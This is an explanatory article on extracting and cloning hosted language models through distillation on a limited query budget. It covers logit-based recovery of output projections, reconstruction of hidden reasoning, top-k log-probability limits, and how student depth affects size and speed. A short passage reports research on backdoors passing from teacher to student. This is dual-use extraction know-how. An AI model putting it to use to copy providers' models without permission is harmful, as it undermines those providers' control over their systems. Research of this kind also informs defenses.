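# Cloning a hosted language model with few queries: how student size, depth and fidelity trade off

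## What it means to clone a hosted model on a query budget

A hosted language model runs on its provider's servers, and outsiders can reach it only through an interface (API) that takes prompts and returns outputs. Users can save those outputs and train another model on them. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. Distillation without the provider's permission counts as model extraction. Each query costs money or uses up part of a quota, so an outsider can collect only a limited number of outputs. How well the student copies the teacher then depends on how much information each output contains and on what kind of student the outsider trains.

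### From a prompt to a probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's first LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has about 100,000. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. A stack of transformer layers updates these vectors. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each vector using information from the vectors before it, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The number of layers is the model's depth. Each layer needs the output of the previous one, so the layers must run in sequence.

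What comes out at the last position, after the last layer, is a single vector of length d, and the prediction of the next token depends on it alone. A final matrix, the output projection W, turns that vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole computation in one line, here with x for the prompt:

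f(x) = softmax(W · g(x))

The function g includes every computation up to the last hidden vector. To write text, the model picks a token from the resulting distribution, appends it to the prompt and repeats the computation.

In LLaMA 7B, W contains roughly 2% of the model's parameters, and g contains nearly all the rest. The model has a width of 4,096, so W has 32,000 × 4,096 parameters, or about 131 million.

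### Copying weights or copying behaviour

One way to clone a model is to recover its weights. For commercial language models, this has worked only for the final layer. Carlini and colleagues recovered the output projection of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, up to an unknown linear transformation. Their method does not reach the earlier layers, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, conclude that current APIs still do not fully hide a model's architecture, but knowing the architecture is far from having the weights.

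Whatever the API's design, someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can at best narrow it down to a family of equivalent networks. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out that many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, in a network with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, multiplying everything that flows into a neuron by a positive number and dividing everything that flows out by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. So does reordering the neurons within a layer.

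The other way is to imitate the model's behaviour without recovering its weights. *Clone What You Can't Steal* (Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by recovering W from leaked logits and training a student to stand in for g. Most people who copy language models don't recover W and only train a student. A student that imitates behaviour need not have the teacher's depth or width, so the copier can choose its size.

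### The distillation loss

Distillation began as a tool for a model's owner. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) built on work by Rich Caruana and collaborators to compress a large model, or an average of several, into one small enough to serve to many users. Their central observation was about the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers. Most are tiny, but some are many times larger than others, and the ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises that a label with only the right answer lacks.

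To make the small probabilities count, Hinton and colleagues divide all logits by a temperature τ before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. The student trains at the same temperature and goes back to τ = 1 afterwards. In the form that Gharami and colleagues use for language models, the loss on one prompt is

L = τ² · KL(p‖q) + λ · CE

Here p is the teacher's softened distribution and q is the student's. The KL divergence, the sum of pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all tokens, measures in nats how far q is from p and is zero when they are identical. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student assigns at τ = 1 to the token that actually comes next in the training text. Gharami and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so that matching the teacher dominates. The factor τ² compensates for softening, which scales the gradients of the first term by about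 1/τ². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to see the loss at work. Suppose the prompt is "The vet examined the", the next word in the training text is "cat", and the two models produce these invented logits:

| Token | Teacher logit | Student logit | Teacher, τ = 1 | Student, τ = 1 | Teacher, τ = 2 | Student, τ = 2 |
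|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 4 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| car | 0 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

Both models put "cat" first with the same probability, so the cross-entropy is −ln 0.867 = 0.143 for either of them and does not reflect that the student ranks "car" above "dog". The KL term does reflect this error. At τ = 2, "cat" contributes nothing, "dog" contributes 0.245 · ln(0.245/0.090) = 0.245, and "car" contributes 0.090 · ln(0.090/0.245) = −0.090, for a sum of 0.155. Multiplying by τ² = 4 gives 0.619, and adding 0.1 × 0.143 for the cross-entropy gives a loss of 0.633. At τ = 1 the KL divergence would be 0.203, so the higher temperature makes the same mistake weigh about three times as much. Gradient descent then raises the student's logit for "dog" and lowers the one for "car".

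This calculation needs the teacher's logits. If the API had returned just the word "cat", the copier could have computed only the cross-entropy.

Hinton and colleagues found a large effect on handwritten digits. The big network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same smaller network made 74 when it was trained to match the big one's soft targets at a temperature of 20. In another test, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias value, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like. A full distribution can teach much more per example than a label, which is useful to someone with few queries.

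### Capability and fidelity

A year later, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied how an outsider could copy a model by querying it. Amazon, BigML and other companies were selling predictions by the query and returned confidence values with each label. For a logistic regression with d inputs, each confidence value gives one equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries usually suffice to solve for the whole model. The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. Their copies agreed with the originals on every tested input and took from 650 queries, for a digit classifier on Amazon, to 4,013, for a decision tree on BigML.

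Copies that exact don't require a definition of a good copy, but a copy of a large neural network can be good in two senses. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish accuracy, the chance that the copy gives the correct answer on the task, from fidelity, the chance that it gives the same answer as the original. For language models, capability is a better word than accuracy because their tasks vary so much. The two conflict when the original makes mistakes. If the original gets 90 of 100 questions right, a copy with perfect fidelity misses the same ten, while a copy that gets all 100 right agrees with the original on at most 90.

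Whether capability or fidelity matters more depends on the copier's purpose. Someone who wants a free substitute cares about capability. Fidelity matters more to someone who studies the copy to attack the original, for instance by searching for inputs that fool both.

Two student language models can solve tasks about equally well but differ widely in how closely their responses resemble the teacher's. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answer 1,000 queries and trained 8-billion-parameter students on the text it returned. One method, SeqKD, trains on the complete responses. Another, Model Leeching, sends its own prompt templates and keeps only the parsed answer. Averaged over six test tasks, the SeqKD student got 61.10% correct and the Model Leeching student 61.05%. The paper also measured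 how similar the students' responses were to the teacher's using BERTScore F1, which compares two texts through the vectors that a separate language model assigns to their tokens and gives identical texts a score of 1. On 3,000 open-ended prompts, the SeqKD student scored 0.337 and the Model Leeching student 0.073.

The tie in capability needs careful interpretation because the students started from a model that already followed instructions. The SeqKD student scored 60.70% after only 100 queries, and much of that ability was probably there before the first query. A benchmark score alone therefore does not measure how much a copier took from the teacher.

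### What counts as the budget

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that describing a copier only by its number of queries, as studies of extraction often do, is not enough. Their framework has three parts. The query budget Q is the total number of calls to the teacher. The data budget D is the number of distinct prompts the copier has. The interface profile describes what the API accepts, what the provider does to the output before releasing it, and what the API returns.

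Q and D need to be kept separate because someone has to write or find good prompts, while price and rate limits restrict the number of calls. In their experiments, Libon and colleagues hold D at 5,231 school mathematics problems and raise Q from D to 4D, or 20,924 calls. When Q exceeds D, the copier can put the same problem to the teacher again, for example after a wrong answer, but when Q is smaller the copier has to choose which prompts to send.

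The interface profile varies by provider and over time. Some APIs let the user write the first words of the model's reply, but Anthropic removed that feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI shows summaries of its o-series models' reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Many providers once returned the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens but have since restricted them. A result obtained under one profile may not hold under another, even at the same Q and D.

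The query budget excludes computation on the copier's own machines. Libon and colleagues do not count filtering the answers or training the student, because the provider controls access to the API but not the copier's hardware. Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *BRIDGE*, a method for distilling large commercial models into very small ones, also leave out local computation, but because they treat running open models locally as costless next to API fees. The convention makes sense for a defender, since a provider can ration only the queries. Ignoring the cost of local computation is reasonable for small students but becomes less so as they grow. The whole procedure of Gharami and colleagues took under 24 GPU-hours with students of fewer than 100 million parameters, but a student a thousand times that size would need far more.

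Le and colleagues give three reasons for measuring the budget in queries rather than tokens or dollars. Providers increasingly set limits or prices per request, choosing a fixed number of prompts is a simpler optimisation problem than filling a token allowance with answers of unknown length, and a query count does not depend on how a particular model splits text into tokens. The pricing claim is the least convincing. Carlini and colleagues note that most APIs charge by the token, so they measure token cost, which determines the bill, separately from query cost, which determines how long an attack takes under a rate limit.

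The same number of queries can return very different amounts of information and cost very different amounts of money. Gharami and colleagues put the price of the earlier attack on small OpenAI models at about $20 for just under two million queries, or roughly a thousandth of a cent each. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 1,536 tokens per answer, so their 1,000 queries could return as much as 1.5 million tokens of training text. An attack that reads only the scores for one next token gets a single position from each query.

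Reported query budgets range from 100 to millions. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues runs at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and the attack by Gharami and colleagues stays below 10,000. According to a 2026 NBC News report cited in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), Google counted more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to clone its Gemini chatbot. The commercial campaigns that Anthropic alleged the same year involved millions of exchanges. Budgets differ partly because copiers have different goals. A copier who wants only a model's skill at mathematics can use every query on mathematics, whereas imitating a general assistant takes prompts from many domains and, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026), typically a much larger budget.

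### Why the copier wants a small student

Tramèr and colleagues listed avoiding the provider's charges as the first motive for extraction, which makes sense only if running the copy costs less than renting the original. A large student uses more memory and computation than a small one for every answer it gives. Hinton and colleagues argued from the owner's side that training can be slow and use huge machines, but a model that serves many users has to be fast and use little computation. Le and colleagues aim for students of at most one billion parameters, small enough to run on a user's own device, where prompts stay private and there are no API charges.

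A small student is also harder to teach. Le and colleagues put commercial teachers at more than a trillion parameters, which must be a guess where providers publish no figures. They argue that direct distillation fails when the teacher is a thousand times larger than the student, because the student lacks capacity. Compensating with more examples would take more queries than the copier's budget allows. The 2015 digit experiments showed the problem on a smaller scale. With 300 or more units in each of its two hidden layers, the student learned about equally well at any temperature above 8. With 30 units per layer, it did best between 2.5 and 4, where the loss gives less weight to the teacher's very low scores. Hinton and colleagues took this as a sign that a student much too small to absorb everything the teacher provides can gain from ignoring part of it.

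## What one query reveals, from plain text to logits

A query to a hosted model can return anything from a short answer to a score for every token in the vocabulary. The table shows what a copier would record at one token position if the teacher were Qwen3-8B, an open model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Each token index takes four bytes and each score takes two, as in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026).

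| What the API returns | Record at one position | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | The token the model chose | 4 |
| Text with reasoning | The same, but at many more positions | 4 |
| Top-20 log-probabilities | 20 tokens and their log-probabilities | 120 |
| Full logits | 151,936 scores | 303,872 |

The last figure overstates the information in the logits. All 151,936 scores are computed from one hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, so anyone who has the output projection can store that vector in 8,192 bytes and recompute all the scores from it.

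### Text as a noisy signal

At a sampling temperature of 1, each token a model generates is a random draw from its next-token distribution. A copier can estimate the probability p of a particular next token by sending the same prompt n times and counting how often the token appears. The standard error of that estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.1 and a standard error of 0.01, the copier needs 0.09/0.0001 = 900 samples. For p = 0.01, the same relative precision means a standard error of 0.001, which takes 9,900 samples. If the API returns log-probabilities and the token is among them, a single reply gives p.

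Rough probability estimates are enough for some purposes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses at most 16 samples per prompt to test where a model came from. With 16 samples, the estimate of a probability of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.075, but the test only needs to rank the probabilities.

Someone training a student would rarely use queries this way. In a 500-token answer, each position has its own distribution, and the text contains one draw from each. The student trains on those draws with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a collapse of the soft target, in which the teacher's distribution is reduced to a probability of 1 on the sampled token and distillation becomes plain fine-tuning on the teacher's text.

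The vet example, in which the student swapped the probabilities of "dog" and "car", shows what the copier loses by seeing only text. The student's loss is 0.143 if the teacher writes "cat", 4.143 if it writes "dog" and 2.143 if it writes "car". Weighted by the teacher's probabilities, these average 0.644, the sum of the teacher's entropy (0.441, the lowest average loss any student can reach) and the KL divergence (0.203). On average, sampled text moves the student toward the teacher's distribution, and with unlimited samples it would lead to the same distribution as training on logits. But the teacher writes "cat" 87% of the time, and those replies don't reveal the student's mistake, while "dog" turns up only about once in nine queries.

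Training a student on its teacher's text alone predates chatbots. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) studies two ways to compress translation models. In word-level distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probability distribution at every position of the target sentence. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher first translates all the source sentences using beam search, which looks for the most likely whole sentence, and the student trains on those translations. *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) credits sequence-level distillation with a gain of up to 4 points on English–German translation in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations.

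Kim and Rush could choose their distillation method because they had their teacher's full distributions. People copying closed models mostly lack that choice, and *SODA* (2026) describes sequence-level distillation as the standard baseline for them. Even full distributions would not always help, because matching them token by token also requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that the strongest closed teachers usually offer neither the distributions nor a shared tokenizer. It also notes a drawback of training on text, which is that text mixes the teacher's decisions with its style. A small student learning which button to click on a web page also has to learn the teacher's phrasing, which is hard for it to predict.

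### What hidden reasoning costs the copier

Many current models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, but commercial APIs typically show at most a short summary of those steps. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured what a copier loses as a result in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. Their main teacher was DeepSeek's R1, an open model whose reasoning anyone can read, so they could train students with and without that reasoning. They trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on R1's output for 10,000 questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

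| Training data from R1 | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Full reasoning and answers | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

Hiding the reasoning lowered the Qwen student's JEEBench score by 22 points and the Llama student's MATH500 score by almost 16. The summaries recovered only 1 to 2.5 points of these losses. Training on answers alone left Qwen worse than it was before. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's makers had already tuned it for MATH500, which would explain why even full reasoning barely helped there. The pattern differed on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where full reasoning raised Qwen's score but lowered Llama's from 13.1% to 9.8%.

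The paper's main claim is that copiers can recover much of what they lose when a model's reasoning is hidden. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to write plausible reasoning to fit the answers and summaries, then trained students on its output. When that separate model was built from a much weaker reasoner than R1, the Qwen student scored 36.3% on JEEBench, two-thirds of the way from its score with answers alone to its score with the real reasoning.

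They then repeated the experiment on a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, where 10,000 queries cost $173. The best Qwen student scored 43.7% on JEEBench, compared with 27.6% for a student trained on the answers alone. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the reconstruction model had learned from R1's reasoning, and a student trained directly on R1's reasoning also scored 43.7% without any data from GPT-5.4 mini. The version built on a weaker reasoner is better evidence, with a score of 31.6%, compared with 19.7% for a student trained directly on the weaker model's reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini's answers therefore contributed something, but the gain over training on them directly was only four points.

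### What the likeliest tokens add

An API that returns top-k log-probabilities gives the copier only the most probable part of each distribution. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability lies outside that part. Their teacher was Qwen3-0.6B, a small model they had fine-tuned on school mathematics. On average, 17.6% of its probability lay outside the top 20 tokens. The copier can compute this total by subtracting the visible probabilities from one, but can't tell how it is divided among the other 151,916 tokens. If the API instead returned raw scores for the top 20, the copier wouldn't know even the total. The distributions that fit a typical reply could then differ by up to 0.908 in total variation, a distance that runs from 0 to 1.

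A common shortcut is to rescale the k visible probabilities to sum to one, do the same with the student's probabilities for those tokens, and train the student to match. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that this loss does not depend on how much probability the student puts on all the other tokens. In their example, the vocabulary has twelve tokens and k is 4. The student starts as a perfect copy, with 20% of its probability outside the top four. Lowering each of the student's logits for those four tokens by ln 6 raises the share outside to 60%. The four probabilities keep the same proportions to one another, so the rescaled loss is still zero, but the true KL divergence has risen from 0 to 0.335 nats.

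Khanbayov and Kurban found the same drift in real training, using Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher, a one-billion-parameter student and k = 256. The teacher had 2.2% of its probability outside the top 256 tokens. A student trained on the rescaled probabilities had 7.8% there, and one trained on the full distribution had 4.7%. Adding the ordinary cross-entropy loss cut the gap to about a quarter. They judge that the practical effect is real but smaller than the effect of the choice of teacher and student.

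Other evidence suggests that 100 log-probabilities are nearly as good as all of them. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) distilled Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into a student of 3.2 billion parameters. They stored the teacher's top 100 probabilities at each position in advance, and the training loss followed almost the same curve as with the full distribution. The student needed to match the teacher's output to perform well. When it did, it scored 59.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 65.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A student that matched only the teacher's intermediate vectors scored about 28% and 4%.

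The study trained no student on text alone, so these results do not measure what logits add to text. The student was also a cut-down version of its teacher, an advantage that an outsider wouldn't have. The evidence on whether truncation is harmless is mixed. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that reported a penalty of 0.11 nats for k = 128.

*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) compares the two directly. The teacher was a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, and the quality score is the average share of the teacher's performance that a student keeps across five benchmarks.

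| Student size | Top-100 logits | Teacher's text | Original labels, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 7 billion | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Logits gave no advantage at any student size. But the two larger students did much better when trained on the datasets' original labels than on any of the teacher's output, so that output was poor training material in this set-up. Logits could still help where distillation works well.

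Where the copier reads the logits may matter more than how many it reads. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned their teacher, raising its GSM8K score from 4.0% to 44.6%, then measured how much of that gain a student starting from the same base model could acquire. The student acquired 12% of the gain from top-k log-probabilities on GSM8K prompts, 56% from full logits on the same prompts, and 96% from the text of 2,000 worked solutions.

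The logits came from the prompts, while the text came from the teacher's own solutions, which demonstrated the skill, so this result does not mean that a sampled token holds more information than a full distribution. On programming tasks, the top-k and full-logit students each acquired about 45% of the gain, and the text-trained student acquired all of it. Fidelity scores can also mislead. In mathematics, the full-logit student closed 99% of the KL divergence to the teacher, measured on unrelated text, but missed almost half of the skill.

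The evidence favours logits for copying a teacher's peculiarities. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) tracked a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, from teacher to student. Students trained on text picked up 77% of the effect that logit distillation passed on in one set-up with Qwen models, and 49% in one with Llama models. Logit distillation transferred more in all three Llama runs, but in one of the three Qwen runs the difference was within statistical error. A copier who wants only the teacher's skills may therefore lose little by using text, provided that it includes the teacher's working, but one who wants the teacher's quirks loses more.

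### What the APIs return in 2026

The major providers document similar limits on log-probabilities. *Echoes within the Reasoning*, a May 2026 paper on watermarking, lists a maximum of 20 per token for OpenAI, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek, and 5 for those of Alibaba's Qwen models that support the feature. Many models return none.

OpenAI's reasoning models are the clearest example of restricted access to log-probabilities. In January 2026, a developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on the company's developer forum, that both models returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off. In March, a user in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quoted the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". That summer, *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained log-probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini,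 but the other closed endpoints it tried refused the request or returned nothing usable. *SODA* treats GPT-5 and Claude as sources of text only.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Among these, Fireworks AI and Azure returned 5 per token, xAI returned 8, and the other providers returned 20.

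Someone copying a recent reasoning model gets its final text and perhaps a summary of its reasoning. Log-probabilities come mainly from older models or from newer ones with reasoning off. Full logits are not available, and in 2024 Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned them. Their work and a parallel study that year showed what full logits would reveal.

### Why logits leak the output projection

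In a toy model with a width of 1 and a vocabulary of three tokens, the output projection W is a single column, say (2, 1, −1), and the hidden vector is a single number. A hidden value of 2 produces the logits (4, 2, −2), and a hidden value of −3 produces (−6, −3, 3). The logits for any prompt are a multiple of (2, 1, −1). An observer who sees that two replies are multiples of each other concludes that the width is 1 and knows the column up to a scale factor. The observer can't determine the scale factor, because a column of (4, 2, −2) with hidden values half as large would give the same logits.

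Real models work the same way with more dimensions. If the logit vectors from n prompts form the columns of a matrix Q, then

Q = W · H

where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors. W has only d columns, so every column of Q lies in the same d-dimensional subspace, even though it has 100,000 entries or more. Once n exceeds d, further replies are combinations of earlier ones.

Singular value decomposition finds this subspace. It splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how much of the matrix lies along that direction. In exact arithmetic, d of the singular values are above zero and the rest are zero. Rounding errors turn the zeros into small values, so researchers find the width, d, by counting the values before the sharp drop. The directions for those d values span the same subspace as the columns of W. This determines W up to an unknown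 invertible d-by-d matrix G, because W · g(x) and (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g(x)) are the same logits. When the width is 1, G is the scale factor of the toy model.

Carlini and colleagues first tried this on six open models, where they could check the results. For five of them, the estimated width was right or off by one. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, and they showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. After they fitted the best G, the typical error in the recovered weights was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for randomly initialised weights.

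With OpenAI's permission, they then tested five of the company's hosted models. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
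| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues extracted the matrix only for ada and babbage, with typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007. The attack cost little money but took many queries. They give upper bounds of 20 million queries for ada's matrix and 40 million for babbage's. The two million queries that Gharami and colleagues attribute to the attack fit only the easier task of finding ada's width.

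Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) reached the same idea independently in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, for less than $1,000. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but the researchers put the width at 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the estimate. About 500 such outputs would explain the difference. From the width, they guessed that the model used around seven billion parameters per token. Both figures are much less certain than the widths OpenAI confirmed for Carlini and colleagues.

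The subspace also works as a fingerprint. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one training checkpoint of a small open model and found that it lay in that checkpoint's subspace but not in those of the checkpoints just before and after. An auditor could use this to detect unannounced changes to a provider's model or identify which model produced a given set of logits.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs in ways that either block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the cost to deter attackers, and warned that their own method lowers that cost for anyone who already has the subspace.

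Current limits on log-probabilities are far too low to give the whole distribution directly. Khanbayov and Kurban tested seven open models with widths (d) from 2,048 to 8,192 and found that someone who already has the output projection can reconstruct the teacher's entire distribution at a position from d + 1 log-probabilities. With fewer, many distributions fit the known values. A teacher of width 4,096 would therefore require 4,097 log-probabilities, about 200 times the usual limit of 20. The published distillation studies they reviewed also used too few log-probabilities per position (k), by factors of 14 to about 500.

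### What the matrix is worth

The output projection W is more useful to a copier when the model is small, because it then holds a larger share of the parameters. In a model of width d, W has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and each layer has about 12d² parameters. With a width of 768, six layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, W has 38.6 million parameters and the layers have 42.5 million. W is then about 48% of the total, assuming that the same matrix also turns input tokens into vectors, as is common in small models. With a width of 8,192, 80 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256, W has 1.05 billion parameters and the layers have 64.4 billion, so W is 1.6% of the total.

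A copier who uses the recovered matrix as the student's final layer does not need to know G, because the student can learn to produce G⁻¹ · g(x) instead of g(x). But the student then has to output vectors as long as the teacher's, and it still has to learn how to compute them through training. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. Finlayson and colleagues likewise argued that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve a model.

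*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) goes deeper into the model, but with much more access than an API gives. It recovers part of the feed-forward network, the small network that follows attention in each layer. The attack assumes that the attacker can feed chosen vectors straight into one such network and read its raw output, and already knows its dimensions, activation function and place in the model. In tests on small image classifiers, Hasan and Vassilev used 8,193 queries to recover the directions of the weight vectors in the feed-forward network's first layer. The average cosine similarity to the true directions was 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the activation function, where 1 is a perfect match. They then fitted the remaining parameters with further queries and put the copied network into the original classifier, which gave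 the same answer as before on more than 92% of images.

The query count grows with the square of the width. Hasan and Vassilev's formula, 2d² + 1, gives 134 million queries for the same measurement on a model with a width of 8,192, and hosted language models do not provide the interface those queries need. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) makes similar assumptions for another type of feed-forward network. It also queries the block in isolation and does not try to recover the block's inputs or outputs from a complete model's responses. Work on attention is so far only theoretical. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses how queries could reveal attention weights in a simplified setting, and describes the result as having no immediate implications.

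## How depth sets a student's size and speed

An outsider can make a student smaller and faster by giving it fewer layers, but how much smaller and faster depends on the rest of the design. Removing a third of the layers can shrink one model by a third and another by only a sixth.

### Counting the parameters

The estimate of about 12d² parameters per layer comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In each layer, attention uses four matrices of d × d numbers. Three of them turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value the model adds in. The fourth matrix combines the results, so attention has 4d² parameters. The feed-forward network has one matrix that expands the vector from length d to 4d and another that shrinks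 it back, which adds 8d². The total is 12d² per layer. With L layers and a vocabulary of V tokens,

N ≈ 12Ld² + Vd

The second term counts the vocabulary matrix once, which assumes that input and output share it. The formula omits small items such as biases.

| Width | Vocabulary | Layers | In the layers | In the vocabulary matrix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 50,257 | 6 | 42.5 million | 38.6 million | 81.1 million |
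| 768 | 50,257 | 4 | 28.3 million | 38.6 million | 66.9 million |
| 8,192 | 128,000 | 80 | 64.4 billion | 1.05 billion | 65.5 billion |
| 8,192 | 128,000 | 53 | 42.7 billion | 1.05 billion | 43.7 billion |

Cutting the small model from six layers to four removes a third of its layers but only 17% of its parameters, because the vocabulary matrix stays the same size. Removing 27 of the large model's 80 layers cuts its parameters by 33%. Many models use separate input and output matrices, which doubles the vocabulary parameters. The small model's reduction then falls to 12%, while the large model's barely changes.

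DistilBERT, a 2019 student of Google's BERT, has half its teacher's 12 layers but is only 40% smaller. The effect is stronger in the tiny BERT models that Turc and colleagues released the same year. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) lists the smallest as having two layers, a width of 128 and 4.4 million parameters. By the formula, its layers hold about 0.4 million of those parameters, or 9%.

The factor of 12 fits the original transformer design better than recent ones. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026) gives a formula for newer layers, which have smaller key and value matrices and three feed-forward matrices instead of two. For Qwen2.5-7B (width d = 3,584), the formula gives 233 million parameters per layer, or about 18d². A copier can therefore compare real models more accurately by using their actual dimensions.

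### Why each layer adds delay

A GPU runs a model's layers one after another but can spread the work within each layer over many processors, so extra width can be handled in parallel while an extra layer adds another step to wait for. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) compares models of 100,000 parameters, from one layer with a width of 125 to ten layers with a width of 40. The shallow, wide models ran significantly faster than the deep, narrow ones and were about as accurate.

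Full-size models show a similar pattern. *Nemotron-Flash* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) timed small open models as they generated about 8,000 tokens for a single user on an H100, a fast data-centre GPU.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 1.2 billion | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 0.5 billion | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 0.6 billion | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 1.5 billion | 34.5 |
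| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 3 billion | 45.5 |

The 24-layer Qwen model took slightly longer than a 16-layer Llama model more than twice its size. Among the three models with 28 layers, the largest had five times as many parameters as the smallest but took only 65% longer. The models also differ in their attention and vocabularies, so depth is probably not the only cause of the differences in time.

Size matters more when memory is the bottleneck. To produce one token, the GPU reads all the weights from memory, together with the keys and values it has stored for earlier tokens. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, writes the shortest possible time as

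t = (W + K) / B

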